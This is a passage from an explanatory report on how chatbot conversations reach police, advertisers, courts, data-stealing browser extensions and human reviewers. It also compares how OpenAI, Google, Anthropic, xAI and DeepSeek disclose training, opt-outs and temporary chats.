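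The post was also in tension with recent remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called for conversations with ChatGPT to have privacy like that of conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. But therapists in much of the United States may or must break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone. A stronger objection to comparing ChatGPT to a therapist is that a therapist knows the patient and does not use software to search millions of other people's sessions for threats.

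Some people blamed OpenAI for the policy, but Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, called it a predictable response to lawsuits and press campaigns that held the company responsible for what unwell users did.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over violent conversations but decided not to report her to the police. The critics who feared in August that the company would report users too readily did not know about this decision. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself (CP24, 2026).

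The earlier ban became public later that month through reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* states that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm with an interest in the dispute, though CP24 also cites a Wall Street Journal report that gun violence scenarios in the posts had alarmed staff.

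The software had found the account and people had read it, so more scanning of conversations would not have helped at this point. The dispute is about what those people did next. The ban also did not keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary acknowledged that the banned user had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name and then gave to investigators.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on February 24 and were disappointed by the meeting. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

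The AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to go further and reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon later said that the company would do so, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Such a review might find another dangerous user, but it could also lead OpenAI to report people to the police months after a reviewer had cleared them, under a looser standard than the one in force when they wrote their messages.

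Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Days later OpenAI published a post on community safety, which Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised for never mentioning Tumbler Ridge. In October OpenAI announced further changes, including letting ChatGPT end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

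British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the company had refused to share the killer's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Eby had said in February that the police already had the transcripts. OpenAI is also contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). Until the conversations become public, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable given what they saw. OpenAI has said it would now report the account, but this doesn't show that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

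### Whether the provider should call the police

The main argument against reporting is that people who have violent thoughts but would never act on them may stop seeking help. A man who tells ChatGPT that he has pictured hitting his wife may want help to make sure he doesn't. If he expects a visit from the police, he may tell nobody, and his wife will be no safer. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning when it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. According to Edelson, it also told a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The argument's strength depends on how many people stay silent for fear of being reported, and the critics Al-Sibai quoted gave no figures.

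Supporters of reporting can reply that a potential victim has no way of knowing about the threat. In June 2025 OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's messages, so not reporting them could not restore her privacy and only kept the information from people who might have been able to protect others. Closing her account stopped OpenAI's product from helping her, at least through that account, but did not warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

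This is a strong argument for reporting a specific, believable threat. It doesn't show that every account worth banning is worth reporting, because a mistaken report can put someone in jail for weeks, which is far worse than losing a chatbot to a mistaken ban. The argument also has little bearing on how widely the software should search. A provider could keep its detector as it is and change only how reviewers treat the few cases that worry them most. It would then send more reports to the police without giving staff more conversations to read.

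Eby argues that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and wants a national minimum. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, also urged ministers to bring chatbots under Canada's planned online harms legislation. A common standard would at least let users know the rule before they type, and a legislature could debate it openly.

If the law punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting an innocent person, they would have good reason to report whenever in doubt. In the invented example above, reviewers who cleared 98% of harmless conversations instead of 99% would report another thousand innocent people to the police.

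## How conversations reach vendors, advertisers, courts and strangers

A provider can usually choose whether to report a user to the police, but not whether to hand over chat logs when a judge orders it to. It may not even know when a browser extension copies a conversation from the user's screen. Providers more routinely send data to the firms they pay for services, and some of the information in conversations is now also used for advertising.

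### Vendors and the promise not to sell

In its US privacy policy of May 18, 2026, OpenAI lists the kinds of firms that receive personal data, but does not name them. They include hosting companies, customer service firms, web analytics services, payment processors, and search and shopping providers.

OpenAI also says in the policy that it doesn't "sell" personal data. It puts the word in quotation marks because some state privacy laws define it. In California, a company sells data if it receives money or something else of value for it. The law treats "sharing" data for targeted advertising as a separate activity, which users can also opt out of. A company can therefore pass data to an advertising platform and still deny that it sells any.

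To promote its own products, OpenAI may send identifiers such as email addresses or cookie IDs to advertising platforms, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI can then check whether someone who saw an Instagram ad for Codex, its coding tool, later signed up. WIRED found the setting that allows this sharing switched on in the two free accounts it tested and off in the two paid ones. OpenAI excludes conversations and uploaded files from this sharing, so the platform may learn that someone uses ChatGPT but not what they typed.

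The promise not to sell also does not cover other transfers that could include conversations. If OpenAI merges with another company or goes bankrupt, it may disclose personal data during the negotiations and transfer it to the new owner "along with other assets". OpenAI may also give third parties de-identified data. When users share information with a search or shopping partner through ChatGPT, the partner's own terms apply. Someone who asks for maternity clothes might reasonably think they have told only ChatGPT about the pregnancy.

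In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, its web analytics vendor. The data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer platform, but no conversations.

### How ads use a conversation

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026 and has been extending them to other regions. The ads are labeled and appear below the chatbot's replies for adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot influence the replies and never receive the text of a conversation.

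Advertisers don't need the text of conversations, because OpenAI matches ads to them itself. According to the advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's system compares the hints and the ad with what the user is discussing. For example, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that someone researching recipes may see an ad for meal kits. If several ads are eligible, the system takes into account how relevant each one is and how much the advertiser has bid.

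The user's settings determine what else the system uses. With personalisation on, it can draw on past chats, memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. With personalisation off, it still uses the current conversation to choose ads, along with basic information such as general location. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that it also uses the type of device. Users can avoid ads altogether by paying for a Plus subscription, accepting lower limits on the Free plan or using temporary chats.

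Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI says it doesn't share users' names, email addresses, IP addresses or memories with them. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages but not the rest of the conversation.

An advertiser could still infer something from a click. If a debt adviser writes a context hint about people who are behind on their rent, the adviser can guess what visitors from that ad were discussing, even though OpenAI has sent no text. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Debt isn't among its examples, and some financial companies may advertise.

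The May 2026 policy also allows OpenAI to receive data from advertisers about what users buy from them, which helps it measure whether the ads work. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* points out that the sentence permitting this was not in earlier versions. OpenAI could then know both what a person asked about and what they bought afterwards.

ChatGPT users can read an explanation of why they are seeing an ad, view the topics OpenAI has used to choose ads for them, and delete that data. OpenAI then removes it from its servers within 30 days.

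Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A user who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots. Meta announced the change in October 2025 and notified users, but it did not offer a way to opt out. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. As with OpenAI's exclusions, users have to trust software to recognise sensitive conversations. "My husband has stopped coming to church with me" might be about religion, a marriage or depression. Like OpenAI, Meta can sell advertisers access to an interested audience without sending them anyone's messages.

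### The New York Times case

A copyright dispute has made millions of ChatGPT conversations accessible to people outside OpenAI, although the users who wrote them are not involved in it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They say OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats the text in its replies. They want the chat logs to find out how often it does so.

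The publishers' first success came on May 13, 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order conflicted with OpenAI's promise to remove deleted conversations within 30 days. OpenAI objected publicly, and its duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025.

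OpenAI and the publishers suing it dispute whether it followed the order. In a July 9, 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI considered complying, decided that this would be hard and kept deleting logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). If the publishers are right, OpenAI deleted more of its users' conversations that summer than its public protests suggested. That would be better for those users' privacy but would leave the publishers with less evidence.

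The two sides also fought over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample did not include business customers' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

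OpenAI then resisted producing the whole sample. It proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those, which would have exposed far fewer people. But a search might miss a reply that repeats an article without naming the newspaper, and the publishers need the unrelated conversations to calculate how common such replies are. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

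Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, because users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. Contextual integrity supports a user who objects that giving a conversation to OpenAI is very different from giving it to a newspaper's lawyers. But the court was weighing privacy against the publishers' need for evidence, and it had ordered OpenAI to de-identify the logs first.

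According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company masked personal details and imposed tight access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. The conversations OpenAI produced on December 15, 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called this version "unusable", and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026. The publishers complain that the new version still hides things they need, such as the names of their own websites.

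Court papers refer to "tens of billions" of consumer logs. If OpenAI drew the sample of 20 million from 40 billion conversations (an invented figure), it would have picked one in 2,000. As a rough estimate, using the earlier formula for contractors, someone with 100 conversations in that period would have about a 5% chance of having at least one in the sample, and someone with 1,000 would have a 39% chance. The publishers' experts can search the sample by computer, so a lawyer has not necessarily read every conversation in it.

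In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), which follows AI copyright cases, published extracts from the order. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are therefore more likely to contain the replies the publishers are looking for.

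According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the set of 78 million conversations had been available for them to inspect since April 2025. The publishers say they had not known this. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, they could already have inspected nearly four times as many conversations as the 20 million that OpenAI was publicly fighting to protect. OpenAI had removed identifying details from the larger set for its own research, but users did not know it was there.

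OpenAI's own account of the case runs to the end of October 2026 and covers the 20 million conversations at length, but it leaves out the March order for another 88 million. Users who follow the case through that account would not learn of the March order. They also cannot look up whether their own conversations are in any of the sets.

OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate case, and complains that both Wang and the Times used this against OpenAI.

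The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, arguing that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions made the sample unrepresentative. As of November 2, 2026, the court had not ruled on the central copyright questions, and both sides were waiting for summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

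### Why a chatbot is not a lawyer or a doctor

Most people in court have more reason to worry about an opponent requesting their own chatbot conversations than about a large sample of many users' conversations. Privilege is the legal right to keep certain confidential communications out of evidence. In the United States, it covers a client's request for legal advice from a lawyer, and federal courts extend it to psychotherapy. Many states also protect conversations with doctors. Each of these rules depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who has a duty of confidentiality. A consumer chatbot has no licence, and its provider generally isn't subject to the federal health privacy law that binds doctors and insurers.

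A federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, applied this reasoning in February 2026 in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, a former finance executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work through possible defences after he learned he was under investigation. FBI agents found the resulting documents when they searched his home, and Rakoff let prosecutors use them. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. He also found that sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

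Rakoff also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. One weakness in this argument is that email services reserve similar rights to disclose messages, yet people don't usually lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a policy that hardly anyone reads can affect what a user may keep secret in court.

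A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a more protective result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare, and the defendants asked for the material. The judge refused their request under the work-product doctrine, which protects documents that people prepare for a lawsuit. A person can lose this protection by showing the documents to an opponent or sharing them in a way that is likely to give an opponent access. The judge found that typing them into ChatGPT did neither, because he regarded the chatbot as a tool rather than a person.

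The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers and used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff left open the possibility of a different result if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use it. Neither decision binds other courts, and neither helps someone who asked a chatbot about a contract or a divorce before expecting a lawsuit.

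In both cases the other side sought the conversations from the user rather than the provider. Opting out of training would not have helped either user, nor would using a provider that refused to share data with anyone.

### When a government asks

Under the policy in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI requires a search warrant or its equivalent when a US authority wants the content of a conversation. A subpoena or another court order is enough for other account information. Investigators must specify the account, the period and the categories of data they want, and OpenAI gives them only that data.

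Foreign authorities usually have to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments to get user data from OpenAI. OpenAI may answer a foreign order directly if a company in that country would have to obey it and disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. In Europe, requests about most users go to OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by a judge.

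The emergency exception from the previous section covers both the American and the Irish company. Outside emergencies, OpenAI normally tells users before it hands over their data, but it may not do so if a warning would be counterproductive, for example because someone else has taken over the account. If a court orders secrecy, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires.

US investigators can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. Deleting a conversation after OpenAI receives such a request doesn't remove the preserved copy. OpenAI says it "may" tell users about a request but doesn't promise to.

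Forbes reported in October 2025 that authorities had used these powers, in what it described as the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The agents asked OpenAI for information about the person who had entered those prompts. A person can therefore become identifiable through a prompt unrelated to any crime if they mention it elsewhere.

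### Shared links that strangers could search

Many users have published their own conversations without meaning to. ChatGPT lets people create a link to a conversation for a friend to read. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations through Google, some about mental health or relationships. The users had ticked a box to make the conversation discoverable, with a note in smaller text that it could appear in web searches. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to take the pages down.

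Users and OpenAI share the responsibility. The users chose to tick the box, but many seem not to have understood what it did, and OpenAI decided to put it next to a button for sharing with friends. OpenAI removed the option, but 404 Media reported that a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of the shared conversations. Neither OpenAI nor the users could take back those copies.

xAI gave users of its chatbot, Grok, less of a choice. When they pressed the share button, xAI put the conversation on a public page that search engines could index, and it did not warn them. Forbes found in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. They included medical questions, at least one password and instructions for making drugs. A user who wanted to show one friend a reply had no reason to expect this, so it is much harder to call it user error.

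Providers also expose logs through poor security. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone else had found it first.

### Extensions that copy the conversation

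Some browser extensions collect chatbot conversations without going through the provider. An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, and many ask for permission to read the pages a person visits. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension people had installed to protect their privacy, was collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. The extension had about six million Chrome users.

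The extension added a script to each chatbot's page. The script intercepted the traffic between the page and the provider's server, copied the user's messages and the replies, and sent them to the extension's maker, even when the VPN was off. Koi found that the collection began with an automatic update in July 2025, so it reached people who had installed the extension earlier without any action on their part. Users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. The extension's privacy policy disclosed the collection of AI conversations and named an affiliated data broker that used the data for commercial analysis.

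Two other Chrome extensions, with about 900,000 users between them, were more plainly malicious. They offered to put an AI assistant in the browser's sidebar and asked for consent to collect anonymous analytics. According to the security firm OX, they then sent complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to the attackers' server every 30 minutes.

Neither a provider's promises nor encryption between the browser and the server prevents this kind of copying, because the extension reads the text in the browser. Deleting the conversation removes only the provider's copy.

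### The routes compared

| Route | Trigger | What the recipient gets | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Ordinary operation of the service | Service providers get whatever data their task requires | General terms in the privacy policy |
| OpenAI's marketing partners | A setting, on by default in the free accounts WIRED tested | Identifiers such as an email address, but no conversations | Policy, help page and an opt-out |
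| Ads in ChatGPT | A conversation that matches an ad | Advertisers get totals of views and clicks | Label on the ad, with an explanation on request |
| Ads from Meta AI conversations | Use of Meta AI where the policy applies | Meta uses the conversation itself; advertisers get no text | Notice of the policy change |
| Civil lawsuits | Court order to a provider, or a demand to the user | Opposing lawyers and experts get logs, de-identified in the Times case | Public statements in the Times case; a direct request if the opponent asks the user |
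| Governments | Warrant for content, or an emergency | Investigators get the data they specified | Usually before disclosure, with exceptions |
| Shared links | The user presses "share" | Anyone with the link, and sometimes anyone using a search engine | Small print for ChatGPT in 2025; no warning for Grok |
| Browser extensions | The user installs the extension or it updates itself | The extension's maker, and possibly data brokers or criminals, get full conversations | Buried in a policy, or misleading |

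## What notices, default settings and opt-outs tell users

Before 404 Media published its first story on Project Lily in September 2026, it asked OpenAI where the company tells ChatGPT users that people may read their conversations. OpenAI did not answer. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing what they type. That is a guess, but a user who wanted to check whether people might read their conversations would have had to leave the chat, find the right help page and work out that its general terms applied to them.

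### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's fullest explanation is on its help page about data in consumer services. By June 3, 2026, before Cox's story, the page had a section on "authorized human access to content" and told readers that OpenAI may send "select portions of content" to service providers for data annotation and safety purposes. Cox's reporting showed how OpenAI was using this permission.

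As of December 2, 2026, OpenAI gives four reasons why its staff or its service providers may open a conversation:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to help a user who contacts support, or to fix problems with the product
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the model, "unless you have opted out"

It then asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

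Readers who already know about Project Lily can recognise it in this text, but others would have to guess that "data annotation" can mean a contractor reading a conversation and rating the replies. OpenAI refers to "a limited number" of its own personnel but gives no figure for its service providers' workers, although Project Lily alone has hundreds. OpenAI also doesn't mention that a reviewer may see a summary of the user's memories.

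OpenAI says on the same page that it monitors and logs all access to user content. So it should be able to find out whether anyone has opened a particular user's conversations, but it does not offer to tell that user.

A user who worries about training is more likely to open another page, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In the August 2026 version, OpenAI explained how to opt out and said that it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, but did not mention human readers. Someone who read only this page could reasonably have assumed that the process was fully automated.

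### How the other services word it

In its Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, Google asks users in bold type not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This is much plainer than OpenAI's "reviewed or used", which doesn't specify whether the reader is a person, as "reviewer" does.

Christakis treats Google's warning as the benchmark for the five services he compared in February 2026. He counts it as an interface warning, although the full sentence is in the Privacy Hub, itself a help page. So Google's advantage over OpenAI is clearer in the warning's wording than in its placement.

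| Service | Where users could learn about human review | Stated retention of reviewed or flagged material |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Mainly the privacy policy and help pages | No separate period |
| Gemini | Bold warning in the Privacy Hub, with details in the policy | Up to three years for reviewed conversations |
| Claude | Mainly help pages | Up to two years for flagged conversations |
| Grok | Help pages and policy | No separate period |
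| DeepSeek | General references in the policy | No clear period |

Anthropic's safety software assigns scores to conversations, and the company also keeps these scores for up to seven years. A score shows that the software flagged something but doesn't contain the conversation. If the software flagged a harmless conversation as dangerous in 2026, the score could last until 2033, five years longer than the text that would show the mistake.

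None of the five companies tells users when a reviewer has selected a particular conversation. Even with Gemini's warning, users must either treat every conversation as one a stranger might read or assume that theirs will not be picked.

### Training by default

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded each policy using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. All six companies trained on consumers' conversations by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The opt-outs varied widely in how easy they were to find and how well they worked. King and colleagues studied documents, so they could compare what the policies allow but not what happens inside the companies' systems.

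Unlike consumers, business customers usually have training turned off by default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on conversations from its business products unless the organisation agrees. An employee who uses ChatGPT at work and at home may therefore have training off in one account and on in the other without having chosen either setting.

King and colleagues also criticised OpenAI for labelling ChatGPT's switch "Improve the model for everyone", which they call "guiltshaming" because it makes refusal seem selfish. The label is accurate, since training can benefit other users, but it omits something users need to know when deciding whether to leave the switch on, which is that people may read their conversations.

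This matters particularly at OpenAI, because the training opt-out also covers human review. Under the fourth reason on the help page, staff and service providers may not open an opted-out user's conversations to improve the model. The switch is therefore a ChatGPT user's main protection against a programme like Project Lily, but its label gives no indication that it affects human review.

### What it costs to opt out

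ChatGPT users who turn off training keep their conversation history and all features. Christakis considers this a good standard for the other services, but Gemini does not meet it.

A single Google setting, "Keep Activity", controls both whether Google saves conversations in the user's history and whether it can use them to improve its AI models. Users who turn it off can't return to a conversation later. Outside the European Economic Area and Britain, they also lose features that depend on saved conversations, such as personalisation. Even with the setting off, Google stores new conversations for up to 72 hours.

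Gemini has one setting for both saving chats and training on them, so someone using it to keep track of a long illness has to choose between having a record they can return to and keeping that record out of training. Many will leave the setting on just for the history, so the number who do is a poor measure of how many are happy to help train Google's models. Google has to store a conversation to show it to the user again, but it doesn't have to train on it, and OpenAI already lets users turn off training separately.

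Grok has separate controls for its use within the social network X and on its own website. On X, users have to go through several menus to reach the training option. Since January 15, 2026, X's terms have given the company a licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out, although xAI might answer that the more specific setting still governs training. DeepSeek mentions a right to opt out in its policy, but in February 2026 it did not clearly explain how to do so.

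### Anthropic's change of terms

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations unless they submitted feedback, and some users chose Claude for this reason. It then reversed the default for its Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until September 28, 2025 to accept the new terms. The acceptance screen included a switch called "Help Improve Claude", which was already on, so anyone who accepted without turning it off allowed training.

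Users had to pass Anthropic's screen to keep using Claude, which gave it a clear advantage over a quiet policy update. New users also see the choice when they sign up. Christakis describes the opt-out as one of the more visible among the five services. But people who want to get back to a conversation often click through such screens, and those who did so accepted the answer Anthropic had preselected.

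The setting that lets Anthropic use conversations to improve Claude also determines whether the company keeps them for 30 days or for up to five years, unless the user deletes them. Anthropic has published its reasons for the two periods, but a user who is willing to help improve Claude may not want their conversations kept for up to five years, and the setting doesn't let them agree to the first without the second.

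Older conversations can also come under the new terms. If a user has accepted the terms and reopens a conversation from before the change, Anthropic applies the user's current training setting to it. Adding one question to an old exchange about a divorce could therefore make that exchange available for training.

### What an opt-out does not undo

An opt-out generally applies only from the moment the user chooses it. OpenAI promises not to train on "new conversations" after that point. Anthropic warns that opting out may not affect training already under way or models already trained. Neither company can easily remove one person's conversation from a trained model, because training spreads its influence across the model's internal numbers.

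Most of that influence is too faint to identify anyone, but models sometimes memorise passages. Christakis recounts that researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, but he cautions against applying this result directly to private conversations. The researchers could prompt the model with a known passage from the book, while an attacker would rarely have the opening lines of a stranger's conversation. There also appear to be few publicly documented cases of chatbots revealing identifiable private conversations in this way.

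After a user opts out of training, Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, and OpenAI may still allow human access to conversations for the other three reasons.

The least obvious exception is that, at OpenAI and xAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. Christakis found xAI's rule on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out. Google's promise not to train on unsaved conversations also applies only if the user doesn't submit feedback.

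Even a user who looks up OpenAI's rules might miss the one about feedback. The August version of OpenAI's explainer in the help centre includes a warning about feedback and instructions for opting out, but the March 13, 2026 version on the main website gives the instructions without the warning.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that a thumbs-down is of little use to its engineers unless they can see what the user asked and what ChatGPT replied, and that users who send feedback are choosing to help. But someone who clicks an icon to praise one reply has not clearly agreed to share everything before it. OpenAI could ask at that moment whether the user wants to share the conversation, and it would lose only the feedback of people who say no.

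### One user's settings

Tom is an invented ChatGPT user who has about three conversations a day. The table shows how the rules OpenAI published between August and December 2026 would apply to him.

| Date | What Tom does | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Opens a free account and leaves the settings alone | Train on his conversations and let people read them to improve the model |
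| October 1 | Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Still use September's conversations, but not train on new ones |
| October 12 | Clicks thumbs-up on a reply about care-home fees | Train on the entire conversation containing that reply |
| October 20 | Opens a temporary chat about his own memory lapses | Keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes |
| November 1 | Deletes all his conversations | Keep copies it has already de-identified and separated from his account, or needs for security or legal reasons |

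After Tom opted out on October 1, about 90 of his conversations from September remained available for training. So did an October conversation in which he rated a reply about fees favorably, though earlier in it he had described his father's dementia and an argument with his sister about money. Tom might believe that everything since October 1 has stayed out of training.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether Tom's click also allows contractors to read the conversation. The help page says people who have opted out are excluded from human review for model improvement, but not whether this still applies when they give feedback. The training explainer makes an exception for feedback and doesn't mention human review. If OpenAI ties permission for human review to permission for training, Tom's click restores both.

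Tom could have protected himself better by deleting his September conversations on the day he opted out. Even then, OpenAI could have kept any that it had already de-identified, and he has no way to find out which ones.

### What temporary chats still allow

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all let users open a conversation that the provider will not train on. ChatGPT's temporary chats also stay out of the user's history and create no memories. Claude's Incognito chats are excluded from training even when "Help Improve Claude" is on.

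A temporary chat still reaches the provider's servers. Like OpenAI, xAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, or longer for legal, compliance or safety reasons. While a copy exists, staff may be able to open it for a safety investigation. Users are mistaken if they take "temporary", which describes how long the conversation lasts, to mean that nobody can read it.

When a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting. If the user has never opted out of training, saving the chat may allow it to be used for training.

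OpenAI has also changed what it tells users about memory. In August 2026 it wrote that temporary chats would not "use or create memories". By December 2, users could choose at the start of a temporary chat whether to personalise it, which allows ChatGPT to draw on existing memories. This could be useful to someone who wants tailored advice without leaving a record, but anyone relying on the August description might be surprised if ChatGPT used old information in a conversation they thought was separate.

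### Whether users read the terms

These distinctions help only people who find them. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States. The researchers recruited participants over four months through LinkedIn, X, Reddit and personal contacts, and avoided mentioning privacy so as not to attract people especially interested in it.

Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.38 for "I review the privacy policy or terms of service" and 2.30 for feeling well informed about privacy and data handling before starting to use a chatbot. The lowest average, 1.98, was for a statement that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly. Most participants therefore seem to use chatbots without reading the terms and without much confidence in what happens to their data.

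The sample was younger and better educated than the American population, with about 61% of participants under 35, so it can't provide a national estimate. Highly educated people may read policies more than others do, so the national average could be even lower, but the survey can't confirm this.

People who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed than those who used them less. Gumusel and colleagues did not test what participants knew, so familiarity may just have made them more confident. People can use a chatbot often without ever seeing the page about human review.

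The survey's results on settings are slightly more encouraging. About 41% of participants said they were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, 30% were neutral and 29% thought it unlikely. These are intentions, and people often do less about privacy than they say they will. If the opt-out applies only to new conversations, changing the setting afterwards would not affect the one they had just finished.

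### Asking the chatbot

A user who doesn't want to read a policy might ask the chatbot about it instead. On February 23, 2026, Christakis asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a consumer conversation would leak to other users or reappear in future replies.

All five replies began by describing the risk as "very low", "extremely low" or "negligible". They then acknowledged that training could let a user's ideas influence what other people see, and recommended precautions such as opting out, using temporary chats and replacing a new concept's name with "Concept X". DeepSeek's reply also advised assuming that other people could read anything the user typed.

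Someone who read only the first line of a reply would have got a very different impression from someone who read to the end. The replies also gave different amounts of detail about the services. Claude's included the date of Anthropic's policy change, the retention periods and the location of the setting. Grok's included the fact that shared Grok conversations had become searchable on the web.

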